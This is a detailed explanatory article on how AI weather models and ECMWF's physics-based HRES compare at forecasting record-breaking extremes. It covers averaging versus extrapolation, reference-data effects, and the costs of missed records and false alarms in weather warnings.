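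Other reports overgeneralized the finding to AI as a whole. Swissinfo reported in its headline that AI fails to predict "extreme weather events", although the study covered only three AI models and only record-breaking weather. A German-language article went further, with a headline that translates as "AI predicts the weather but not the catastrophes". According to ICREA's *KI sagt das Wetter voraus, aber nicht die Katastrophen* (2026), the article used comments that Markus Donat of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center had given to the Science Media Center.

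The most misleading example is probably heise online's story, which opened with WeatherNext 2 as its example of a modern AI model. Zhang and colleagues had not tested that model. Wessel and colleagues later did, and found that it forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

The authors bear some responsibility for this. They wrote about "the examined AI models" in the abstract, but about "current AI models" and "the current generation" in the discussion. KIT likewise called the tested models the "currently leading" ones in its release. By April 2026, Google DeepMind's GenCast had been public for more than a year. A journalist working from these texts had little reason to suspect that newer models might behave differently.

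Press coverage also contained smaller errors. Fast Company named the journal as *Science* instead of *Science Advances*, and Meteorological Technology International attributed to Engelke a sentence that the Geneva release attributes to Zhang.

### What the authors have said since April

The authors wrote that AI ensembles "likely face similar extrapolation challenges", but did not claim to have tested them. Engelke also told Tandon that models which produce several possible futures are more likely to capture a record. The two statements are compatible. If an AI model's forecasts all run somewhat too cool before a record heatwave, a single forecast may stay below the record while five members of a 50-member ensemble exceed it. The forecaster would then at least see a 10% chance of a record, even if the true chance was 30%.

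Zhang and Engelke still expected this in June, when they told Dumé they were testing AI ensembles. They were also building their own AI models to forecast extremes better, possibly as hybrids with physics-based models.

Zhang drew more guarded conclusions in his next published comparison, in October, than in the April paper. He and his co-authors Biegert, Allen and Lerch wrote that it is difficult to draw general conclusions about whether AI models are "worse" or "better", because the answer may change with the weather variable, the region and the period. They also found that the differences in score came mainly from miscalibration. The AI and physics-based models differed more in how far off their values were than in how well they separated the more extreme cases from the rest.

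That explanation is more hopeful for AI, because weather services routinely correct miscalibrated forecasts. But Biegert and colleagues derived their corrections from the same 2022 outcomes they used to score the forecasts, and a forecaster could not have known those outcomes in advance. A weather service would have to derive its corrections from earlier years, which may have had few comparable events.

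DWD funding supported Biegert's work on the June paper with colleagues, which proposed a fairer way to compare the two kinds of model on extremes. The October paper with Zhang builds on that method but also covers only single forecasts, so it doesn't test the authors' expectation that AI ensembles would share the weakness.

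## Whether AI models fail to extrapolate or forecast an average

The AI models underestimate record heat, cold and wind, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the models' failure to extrapolate beyond their training data. Wessel and colleagues think much of the shortfall comes from averaging, because a network trained on squared error predicts the mean of the outcomes still possible, which is milder than the most extreme of them. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues make the same argument in *Beyond the record* (2026).

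The two explanations lead a weather service to opposite decisions. If AI models can't forecast values beyond those in their training data, running one 50 times won't help, because all 50 forecasts will stop short of the record. If the models only forecast an average, the service can switch to AI models that forecast the whole range of outcomes and use those to estimate the chance of a record.

### How a perfect average misses extremes

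Suppose a model forecasts 36 °C for Thursday afternoon, and that over many afternoons with the same starting information, temperatures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of exactly 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The forecast has no bias over all these afternoons. But if we judge it only on the afternoons that went above 38 °C, it appears much too cool, because each was more than 2 °C hotter than forecast.

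To calculate the average shortfall, let m be the forecast, σ the standard deviation and r the threshold. The threshold then lies a standard deviations above the forecast, where

a = (r − m) / σ

Let φ(a) be the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) the area under it to the left of a, so that 1 − Φ(a) is the chance of crossing the threshold. Measured in standard deviations, the average of all outcomes beyond a is the integral of zφ(z) from a to infinity, divided by that chance. The integral equals φ(a), so in degrees

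average shortfall = σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

| Threshold | Distance above the forecast | Chance of crossing it | Average shortfall on afternoons that cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 2 °C | 16% | 3.1 °C |
| 40 °C | 4 °C | 2.3% | 4.7 °C |
| 42 °C | 6 °C | 0.13% | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, by 1.7 or 1.8 °C for each 2 °C increase in the threshold. Zhang and colleagues took a similar linear pattern in their own results as a sign that AI forecasts have an implicit cap. The forecast in this example produces the pattern without a cap.

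The result holds for any distribution, not only the bell curve. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never lowers the average of the remaining outcomes, because it removes only the mildest ones. The forecast stays the same, so the shortfall can't shrink.

Their proof holds for a fixed forecast, however, and real results pool many different ones. A day that beats a record by 6 °C is rarely a one-in-740 surprise after a forecast of ordinary heat. More often, the forecast was already very hot. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the perfect mean forecasts also follow a bell curve from day to day, and that the spread around them is always σ. Then

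average shortfall = (σ² / s²) × (temperature reached − usual temperature)

where s is the standard deviation of the actual temperatures for that place and month. Take s as 4 °C and the old record as 12 °C above the usual temperature. If σ is 2 °C, the average shortfall is 3 °C for a day that just reaches the old record and 4.5 °C for a day 6 °C beyond it. If σ is 1 °C, the figures are only 0.75 and 1.1 °C. The line is still straight but much flatter than in the table, and halving the uncertainty cuts the shortfall to a quarter.

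### Testing averaging against the forecasts

Uncertainty grows with lead time, so averaging should mute extremes more in ten-day forecasts than in two-day ones. A cap set by the training data should be about the same at any lead time. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted how many records each model predicted over land in 2020, on a 1.5° grid (about 170 km at the equator).

| Records forecast | Heat, 2 days ahead | Heat, 10 days ahead | Wind, 2 days ahead | Wind, 10 days ahead |
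|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 5,489 | 4,874 | 4,438 | 4,681 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 1,966 | 1,210 | 681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 4,100 | 1,344 | 1,452 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 1,158 | 1,096 | 38 |

FuXi's numbers collapse and GraphCast's fall by about half, as expected if the models forecast an average. The numbers for HRES, a single simulation with no averaging, change little. Pangu-Weather's also change little, probably because its developers trained it on steps of a day or less, over which there is less uncertainty to average. GraphCast was trained on forecasts up to three days long, and FuXi on longer ones.

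Averaging explains the AI models' errors less well at short lead times. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at these lead times, when forecasting the mean should reduce accuracy least. On the coarse grid, GraphCast's RMSE two days ahead was just under 1 °C across all weather. If GraphCast forecast the mean perfectly, that would also be the typical uncertainty, and in the simple model above, each extra degree beyond the record would add only about 0.06 °C to the shortfall. The true figure could be much higher, because records are probably broken by the largest margins in places and seasons where the weather is least predictable. Even so, averaging seems too weak to explain most of the growth in error that the team found at two days.

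Averaging also doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. In the earlier ensemble example, there was a 24% chance of 42 °C and a 76% chance of 37 °C. The mean forecast was 38.2 °C, so it is 3.8 °C too cool on every day that reaches 42 °C. A single realistic simulation gives 42 °C on 24% of those days and 37 °C on the rest, so its average shortfall is also 3.8 °C, but its RMSE is higher, at 4.4 °C. Unlike the mean forecast, though, it predicts more than 40 °C on some of the hot days. Averaging can therefore explain why the AI models forecast too few records, but a perfect mean forecast would still have had a lower RMSE than HRES on the records that occurred.

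Wessel and colleagues found that HRES lay above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of heat records in 2022. They attribute its low errors on records to a single run not shrinking towards the mean. But HRES must also have had some other advantage, because a randomly chosen member of a well-calibrated ensemble would lie above the mean only about half the time, even on record days. In 2022 HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble, and the data that Wessel and colleagues used as the truth, HRES-fc0, came from the same high-resolution model.

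The choice of reference data turns out to matter a great deal for temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the heat records in ERA5 for 2020 and checked the same two-day forecasts against each dataset in turn:

| RMSE on ERA5 heat records | Checked against ERA5 | Checked against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
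| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

All three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5 but lose to it when scored against HRES-fc0. Cold records show the same reversal. A mismatch between datasets is present from the start of a forecast, while uncertainty about the weather starts small and grows. The mismatch therefore matters most at short lead times, which may partly explain why the gap was widest there.

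On this grid, HRES has an RMSE of 0.87 °C and GraphCast 1.42 °C in the equivalent of the April study's main comparison, which checks each type of model against its usual reference. That setup favoured HRES because the records came from ERA5. When Van Velthoven and colleagues took the records from HRES-fc0 instead, the RMSE of HRES rose to 1.16 °C. This roughly halves its lead over GraphCast, although the comparison is loose because the two sets of records differ.

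HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records whichever dataset was used to identify the records or check the forecasts, so its lead on wind is harder to attribute to the choice of dataset. Against ERA5, some of this lead may come from forecasting strong wind too often, since HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and ERA5 contains only 2,676. But HRES-fc0 contains 5,096, and HRES was still more accurate than the AI models when that dataset was used for both purposes. The AI models in this comparison had learned from ERA5's weaker winds, so their errors could reflect the training data rather than an inability to extrapolate.

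Zhang and colleagues checked records that HRES and the operational GraphCast had both forecast, which avoids choosing events by their outcome. A perfect mean forecast has no bias on events chosen by what was forecast, and no other forecast based on the same information can have a lower expected squared error. GraphCast should therefore have had the lower error, but HRES did. Either GraphCast's forecasts were not perfect averages, or the reference data favoured HRES.

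Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the check with the versions of the AI models that start from ERA5, and the result again depended on the reference dataset. In the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast's RMSE against ERA5 was 1.07 °C, compared with 1.31 °C for HRES. Against HRES-fc0, GraphCast's RMSE was 1.09 °C and that of HRES was 0.90 °C. For wind, the AI models did better against ERA5, but the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. Extrapolation is therefore a possible cause of the April results, but it has not been established.

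### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Comparing finished models can't isolate extrapolation, because they differ in training data, grids and starting states. A cleaner test is to train the same network twice and change only the extremes in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the historical record.

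The team trained one version of the model on all the data and another without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, which have sustained winds above about 50 metres per second. They tested both on Category 5 storms, whose winds exceed 70 metres per second. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms.

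Averaging can't explain this difference, since both versions learned in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that FourCastNet cannot extrapolate from weaker cyclones to the strongest ones. But the test was harsh, because the training data stopped some 20 metres per second below the storms the network had to forecast, whereas many of the records in the April study exceeded the old limit only slightly. Later models may also extrapolate better.

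The team also tested removing strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the Atlantic or the Pacific. Those versions of FourCastNet still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned how such storms behave from the other one. Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago called this "an encouraging finding that was not expected" in Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026).

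### The 2024 Dubai rainfall

Researchers were able to study the same effect outside the tropics in a real storm, which flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. The wettest station in the United Arab Emirates recorded 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*.

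Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how well three AI models forecast the event. They averaged the rain over a square 100 km across and treated ERA5 as the truth because the models were trained on it. By this measure, the storm peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a 12-hour maximum of 33 mm there between 1979 and 2021.

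Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS (ECMWF's own AI model) both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead. The case shows that an AI model can forecast values far beyond a local record, but not that AI was better, because ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

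FuXi's later forecast helps to separate the two explanations. One day ahead, it gave 44 mm, well above the old maximum. The network and its training data hadn't changed since the weaker forecast four days earlier, so a fixed cap at the local record can't explain that forecast. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the underestimate to smoothing. Neural networks learn large weather patterns more easily than small ones, and training also discourages sharp detail. A model that forecasts a downpour slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the rain that didn't fall and once for the rain it missed, so it scores better by forecasting a broad area of moderate rain.

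The team considered two ways GraphCast could have forecast so much rain. It might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the team calls "translocation". The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, the kind of low-pressure system that brings much of the rain outside the tropics. The training data contained many such cyclones between 20° and 50° N with as much rain or more.

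The team then trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. The peak in GraphCast's forecast fell from more than 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm, but it should have stayed the same if the model had relied on local storms. The altered model still forecast the storm's circulation correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed over 72 test forecasts from 2024.

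This is strong evidence that GraphCast's Dubai forecast depended on storms in other places, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. In the cyclone experiment, the researchers removed the strong storms, whereas here they kept the heavy storms' winds and humidity and changed only the rainfall. This taught the network that such conditions never bring more than 30 mm, so even a network that could extrapolate well would have underestimated the rain in Dubai. Training GraphCast from scratch without the heavy storms would have been a better test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

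The Geneva–Karlsruhe team also found large errors on storms well within the range of the training data. They picked five of the wettest extratropical cyclones of 2020 to 2023, which brought around 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Extrapolation can't be the problem, because GraphCast's training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The team chose these storms for how much rain fell, so even a perfect mean forecast would have underpredicted them somewhat.

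### Why a local record may be familiar weather

GraphCast uses the same learned numbers at every point on its grid, together with information about each location, so what it learns about a storm over one region can change its forecasts everywhere. Sun and colleagues also found that areas from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influenced a six-hour rain forecast for Dubai. This shows that the model's forecasts don't depend only on local conditions, though it doesn't prove that the model learned from storms in those areas.

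The April study's records, by contrast, are local, so many of them may be ordinary weather somewhere else. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, for example, but that temperature was already common in southern Spain. A global model's training data would have included many afternoons that hot, though none over English soil and in English summer daylight.

The new element can be a combination of conditions, as it was in Dubai. The southerly wind and the humidity were each near the top of their local range but not unprecedented. Together they produced a larger northward flow of moisture than any in the local training data, though similar storms elsewhere in the 20° to 50° N band had carried just as much.

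Zhang and colleagues have a formal reason for calling local records extrapolation. By one common definition, extrapolation means going outside the convex hull of the training data, which contains every training example and everything between them. If a single value goes beyond its previous range, the whole state lies outside the hull. But a global weather state contains millions of values, and they cite an argument that with so many dimensions almost any new example is likely to fall outside. Ordinary weather would then require extrapolation too, and AI models forecast it well. Being outside the hull is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast will fail. It matters more whether the training data contain weather that develops in a similar way.

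This also reconciles two University of Chicago announcements that seem to contradict each other. In its coverage of the cyclone study, *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* reported that neural networks cannot forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. In October 2026, the university announced that AI models can predict unprecedented extremes by learning from other regions. An event can be unprecedented in one region and still lie within the scope of global training data.

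The cyclone and Dubai experiments concern storms and rain, so they don't directly show how AI models handle heat unprecedented anywhere in the world. Wessel and colleagues say their results on record heat do not rule out a limit to extrapolation. They also tested local records. A temperature of 41 °C in London would have many precedents in hotter countries, but 55 °C in Kuwait would have almost none anywhere.

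## Missed records, false alarms and the cost of a warning

A weather service that relies on a forecast can miss dangerous weather or warn of weather that never comes. The April study's RMSE on records leaves out these false alarms. When they are included, the ranking of HRES and the AI models depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often judges forecasters only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, six scientists and a government official went on trial for not having warned the public. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the case to illustrate how always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy if people check forecasts only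 after one has happened.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything knowable in advance, which explained a third of the variance. A second forecaster always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
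|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall but better on the extreme cases. In those cases, the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low on average. Adding any amount less than twice that shortfall, or about 2.8, lowers the average squared error, and the extremist adds 2.5.

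The same thing happens outside weather and earthquakes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the managers check their demand forecasts only on such days, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low.

Exaggerating gives a forecaster less of an advantage on extreme cases when outcomes are easier to predict, because the perfect forecast then underestimates those cases by less. When Lerch and colleagues made their simulated outcomes highly predictable, the extremist scored worse than the perfect forecaster even on the extreme cases. Weather is most predictable a day or two ahead, when HRES also had its largest lead on records. The dilemma is therefore a weaker explanation for that lead than for the smaller one at longer range.

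To address the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues reported other measures alongside the RMSE on records. One was the error over all weather, which was similar for every model. They took this as a sign that no model was artificially exaggerating extremes. This check would expose a forecaster who added 2.5 every day, but it could easily miss a model that exaggerated only on near-record days, which are a tiny share of all days. Their precision–recall curves, on which HRES also led, are better evidence because they account for false alarms.

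AI models can also beat HRES when only extreme cases are scored. In *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori (2024) calculated the RMSE on the most extreme 5% of values in 2020. GraphCast beat HRES on heat, cold and wind at most lead times, while Pangu-Weather was closer to HRES. But these extremes were much milder than records. For their global results, Olivetti and Messori pooled values from the whole world before taking the top 5%, so an ordinary afternoon in the Sahara could count as a "hot extreme". They also checked every model against ERA5, the data used to train the AI models.

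### Three scores for the same forecasts

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang and Lerch, tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a newer AI model from Microsoft, on records over land in 2022, defining records as in the April study. None of the AI models was trained on data from that year. All four models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, and the team used the same analysis to check their forecasts at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days.

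The team then scored the same forecasts in three ways. Let x be the forecast, y the observed value and t the old record. The *outcome-weighted error* is the square of the April study's main measure:

outcome-weighted error = average of (x − y)² over cases where y > t

Forecasting the average of the record-breaking outcomes every day, however unlikely a record is, minimises it.

The *threshold-weighted error* averages over all cases, including false alarms. Its formula depends on whether x and y are above the old record, which is 41 °C in this invented example.

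| Case | Forecast | Observed | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 42 °C | 43 °C | 1 | (x − y)² = 1 |
| Miss | 40 °C | 42 °C | 4 | (y − t)² = 1 |
| False alarm | 42 °C | 40 °C | not counted | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) = 3 |
| No record forecast or observed | 39 °C | 40 °C | not counted | 0 |

The miss and the false alarm are both wrong by 2 °C, but the false alarm adds three times as much to the threshold-weighted error. Biegert and colleagues say this ratio follows from the mathematics and does not reflect the errors' practical consequences. A miss also adds the same amount however low the forecast was, so forecasts of 40 °C and 30 °C add equally to the error if the afternoon reaches 42 °C.

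The third score is the *threshold-weighted potential CRPS*, where CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts. To calculate it, the team first turned each single forecast into probabilities. For every model, grid cell and lead time, they looked at which outcomes had followed low, middling and high forecasts, and gave each forecast a matching set of probabilities. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not imply cooler weather. The score is then

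potential score = average of ∫ (G(z) − H(z))² dz, for z from 0 upwards

where G(z) is the probability that the temperature goes no more than z degrees above the old record. H(z) is 1 if the temperature stayed within that limit and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a model forecasts 39 °C on four afternoons, and one of them reaches 42 °C, a degree above the record. Recalibration turns each forecast of 39 °C into a 25% chance of 42 °C. The potential score is then 0.75² = 0.56 for the hot afternoon and 0.25² = 0.06 for each of the others, or 0.19 on average. If another model forecasts 39 °C for the hot afternoon and 36 °C for the other three, it scores a perfect 0, although it never forecast a record. A model can therefore get a good potential score by distinguishing the hot afternoon from the others, even if all its temperatures are too low.

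The ranking changed with the score:

- By outcome-weighted error, HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, as in April. Pangu-Weather was generally worst.
- By potential score, HRES no longer led consistently. Aurora was best for heat ten days ahead, and both Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold at medium and long lead times. For wind, the differences between models shrank as lead time grew.
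- By threshold-weighted error, Aurora was generally best for all three types of record, and HRES was well behind every AI model at longer lead times.

A model with a low threshold-weighted error is not necessarily useful for warnings. A model that never forecast a record would have no false alarms. Pangu-Weather came close to that for cold, missing 94% of records, yet it still had a lower threshold-weighted error than HRES at longer lead times.

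### How often each model missed a record

The simplest results in the October study are counts of misses and false alarms, summarized in the table below. The miss rate is the share of observed records that a model failed to forecast. The false alarm ratio is the share of its record forecasts that were wrong. The last column gives the number of record forecasts per 100 observed records.

| Records in 2022 | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Forecasts per 100 records |
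|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 94 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 48 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 10 |
| | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 99 |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 27 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 18 |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 15 |

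HRES missed the fewest records of every type, but about two-thirds of its heat record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora forecast heat records a quarter as often as HRES, and about 70% of those forecasts were right. False alarms made up 65 to 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error, while misses made up most of the error for Aurora and Pangu-Weather.

Precision and recall can be combined by taking the square root of their product, which for rare events is close to the correlation in the April study. On this measure, HRES and Aurora score about the same for record heat (0.43 and 0.44) and record cold (0.53 and 0.52), though they make different mistakes. Their mistakes also differ for wind records over land, where Aurora does clearly worse than HRES (0.25 against 0.38).

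HRES forecast too many heat records on land outside Antarctica, with 152 forecasts per 100 records. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, it made only 36 forecasts per 100 records, and its miss rate rose to 84%. Over this wider area, Aurora beat HRES on heat at all lead times, even by outcome-weighted error, which tends to favour frequent forecasts of extremes. The land figures matter more for most public warnings, but the difference shows that a correction that works in one place may be wrong in another.

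The analyses used as the truth probably favour HRES slightly, because ECMWF produces them with the same forecasting system. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with weather station measurements.

### Similar information, different calibration

To find out why the models' scores differed, the team split the threshold-weighted error into three parts:

average error = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

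*Uncertainty* reflects how variable the observed extremes were, and is the same for every model. *Discrimination* measures how well the forecasts distinguish extreme cases from the rest. *Miscalibration* is the error that would disappear if someone replaced each forecast with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts.

Discrimination was similar for all four models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. The models differed mainly in miscalibration, which grew sharply with lead time for HRES. Part of that growth follows from the team's definition of calibration, which requires that when a model forecasts 42 °C, the average outcome is 42 °C. A single simulation such as HRES would not meet that standard even if its physics were perfect, because the outcomes after its most extreme forecasts would on average be milder than forecast. The authors accept that this kind of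 calibration may not be a sensible requirement for a physics-based model.

The finding also seems to conflict with the April study's precision–recall curves, but the methods differ. Zhang and colleagues applied the same adjustment to all locations and asked only whether a record occurred. Biegert's team also considered how far the temperature went beyond the record, and adjusted each grid cell separately, which can remove local errors that a single adjustment leaves in place.

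Biegert and colleagues introduced the potential score for extremes in June 2026, in a study with Annika Alber as a co-author in place of Zhang. They applied it to the April study's models for 2020, on a 1.5° grid and with ERA5 as the truth. GraphCast beat HRES on every type of monthly record at every lead time tested, including records for 24-hour rainfall, where its advantage was largest at short lead times. The rainfall result is weak evidence about rain on the ground, however, because ERA5's rainfall data contain errors.

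When the team used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, the operational version of GraphCast still generally beat HRES, but its extra training had included 2020, the test year. The October study avoided this overlap by testing 2022, and HRES did best on the potential score at short lead times. At individual grid points in 2020, for values above the local 99th percentile, there was no model significantly better than all the others in 97% of cases.

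It matters more to a weather service that both studies recalibrated the forecasts on the same outcomes they used to score them, so the potential score is a best case. To see how much of that score a forecaster could achieve in practice, the June team derived the recalibration from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. They could do this only for Pangu-Weather and HRES, the two models with forecasts for all three years. For the highest and lowest 1% of values, the two models mostly kept their ranking, but both scores worsened by more than the difference between them.

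The test failed completely for records because this kind of recalibration can only give probability to values that occurred in the data used to derive it. The team based the old records on data up to 2019, so no value from 2018 or 2019 could exceed them. The recalibrated forecasts therefore gave a new record a probability of zero, whatever the model had forecast, and HRES and Pangu-Weather received identical scores. The AI models may contain as much information about records as HRES does, but this method can't extract it in advance.

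### Comparing the cost of misses and false alarms

None of these scores gives the balance between misses and false alarms that a particular city or hospital would choose. A simple calculation can, if the user knows roughly what each error costs. Suppose each warning costs C, whether or not the event happens, and each missed event causes a loss L that a warning would have prevented. Then

total cost = C × number of warnings + L × number of misses

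As an illustration, suppose a service issues a warning whenever its model forecasts a record. For every 100 heat records over land in 2022, HRES would produce 152 warnings and 47 misses, and Aurora 38 warnings and 73 misses. HRES is cheaper when

152C + 47L < 38C + 73L

114C < 26L

C/L < 0.23

If a warning costs less than about 23% of the loss it can prevent, the additional records that HRES catches are worth its many false alarms. The same calculation for all three types of record gives:

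| Records | HRES: warnings, misses | Aurora: warnings, misses | HRES is cheaper when C/L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 152, 47 | 38, 73 | 0.23 |
| Cold | 94, 49 | 45, 65 | 0.33 |
| Wind | 99, 62 | 15, 90 | 0.33 |

Suppose a heat warning costs €10,000 and can prevent a loss of €100,000. Over 100 records, the service would spend or lose €6.2 million with HRES and €7.7 million with Aurora, compared with €10 million if it never warned. If each warning cost €40,000, the total would be €10.8 million with HRES and €8.8 million with Aurora. HRES would then be worse than no warnings, because its false alarms would cost more than its hits saved.

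In general, warnings are worth issuing only if C/L is below the model's precision. For heat records, this limit is 0.35 for HRES and 0.71 for Aurora. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are never the cheapest choice for any type of record.

A user's C/L depends on what they do with the warning. Phoning elderly residents or opening a cool public building costs little compared with a death, so C/L is low and HRES has the advantage. Closing schools or stopping work on a building site costs much more and may prevent a smaller loss, so two users in the same city could reasonably prefer different models.

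The break-even values depend on several assumptions. The counts pool lead times from one to ten days, so they mix forecasts a service would act on with forecasts too uncertain to use. They also treat each grid cell separately, whereas a service warns whole districts or regions. If a model puts a record one cell too far east, the error is counted as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a regional warning would have been correct. The calculation also assigns the same loss to every record, although a day 5 °C beyond the old record would probably do far more harm than one that barely breaks it. AI models underestimate the biggest records most, so this assumption probably makes Aurora look better than it is.

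It also assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss L. If people can prevent only half the damage, L should count only that half, and HRES is then cheaper for heat only when a warning costs less than about 12% of the total damage.

### Warning at a lower forecast value

The calculation so far assumes that a service takes each forecast at face value, but it doesn't have to. Biegert and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows that extreme heat has often followed similar forecasts can treat a forecast below the warning threshold as a sign of danger. A service could set a lower trigger for a model that runs too cool, for example by issuing a 40 °C warning when the model forecasts 38.5 °C.

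The best trigger follows from the same costs. If the chance of reaching 40 °C is p, not warning costs pL on average and warning costs C, so the service should warn when

p > C/L

The table shows the lowest forecast at which a warning about 40 °C is worthwhile, assuming outcomes follow a bell curve around the forecast. This threshold depends on the forecast's uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of the curve.

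| C/L | Trigger if uncertainty is 1 °C | Trigger if uncertainty is 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.7 °C | 37.4 °C |
| 0.25 | 39.3 °C | 38.7 °C |
| 0.5 | 40.0 °C | 40.0 °C |

If a model forecasts the average outcome, waiting for a forecast of 40 °C before issuing a warning makes sense only for a user whose C/L is 0.5. Most warnings probably have a much lower C/L, so comparing Aurora and HRES without adjusting the trigger understates what Aurora could offer with a well-chosen one. A service could also adjust the trigger for HRES, but lowering it for either model always brings more false alarms. When a forecast is exactly at the trigger for a C/L of 0.1, nine out of ten warnings will be wrong.

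The right trigger is hard to find for events that rarely happen. In the June study, two-thirds of grid points had no monthly heat record in 2020, and 93% had no cold record. A national service may therefore have few or no local examples for learning how far a model falls short.

A correction could use examples from many places, since GraphCast's errors on heat records were similar across regions and seasons. But the errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, so a correction based on records broken by small margins would be too small for the most extreme ones.

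Another option is to fit a smooth curve to ordinary weather and extend it beyond the old record. Unlike the June method, this can give new records a probability above zero, but that probability may be wrong. Wessel and colleagues tested a standard correction of this kind on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Before correction, the ensemble forecast too few heat records, with 148 occurring for every 100 its probabilities implied. Afterwards it forecast too many, with only 72 occurring for every 100 implied.

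A trigger may also stop suiting a model when the model changes. ECMWF usually updates its physics-based model once or twice a year, and developers retrain AI models. An AI model needs so little computing that it can be rerun over decades of past weather, which would provide many more examples for choosing a trigger. But the model was trained on most of those years, so a trigger chosen from them could be too high for new weather.

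### Late warnings and public trust

A forecast that is too cool can delay a warning as well as prevent it. Suppose 28 °C is usual for the time of year, daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, and an afternoon is going to reach 42 °C. In the simple model used earlier to explain averaging, the forecast for that afternoon is on average

28 + 14 × (1 − σ²/16)

where σ is the forecast's uncertainty. It reaches 40 °C only once σ has fallen to about 1.5 °C. A service that acts on a 10% chance of 40 °C can warn when σ is still 2.4 °C. If the uncertainty is 2.4 °C six days ahead and 1.5 °C three days ahead, the lower trigger gives people three extra days.

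A late warning still counts as a hit in the October table, but it may prevent only part of the loss. Let e be the share of L that people still have time to prevent. The total cost is then

C × warnings + L × misses + (1 − e) × L × hits

If e is 0.5, a late warning leaves half as much loss as a miss. How often warnings would be late can't be determined from the October data, because the counts don't include when each model first forecast an event. HRES is also a single simulation, so it may forecast a record on Monday, drop it on Tuesday and forecast it again on Wednesday, leaving the forecaster to decide which run to believe.

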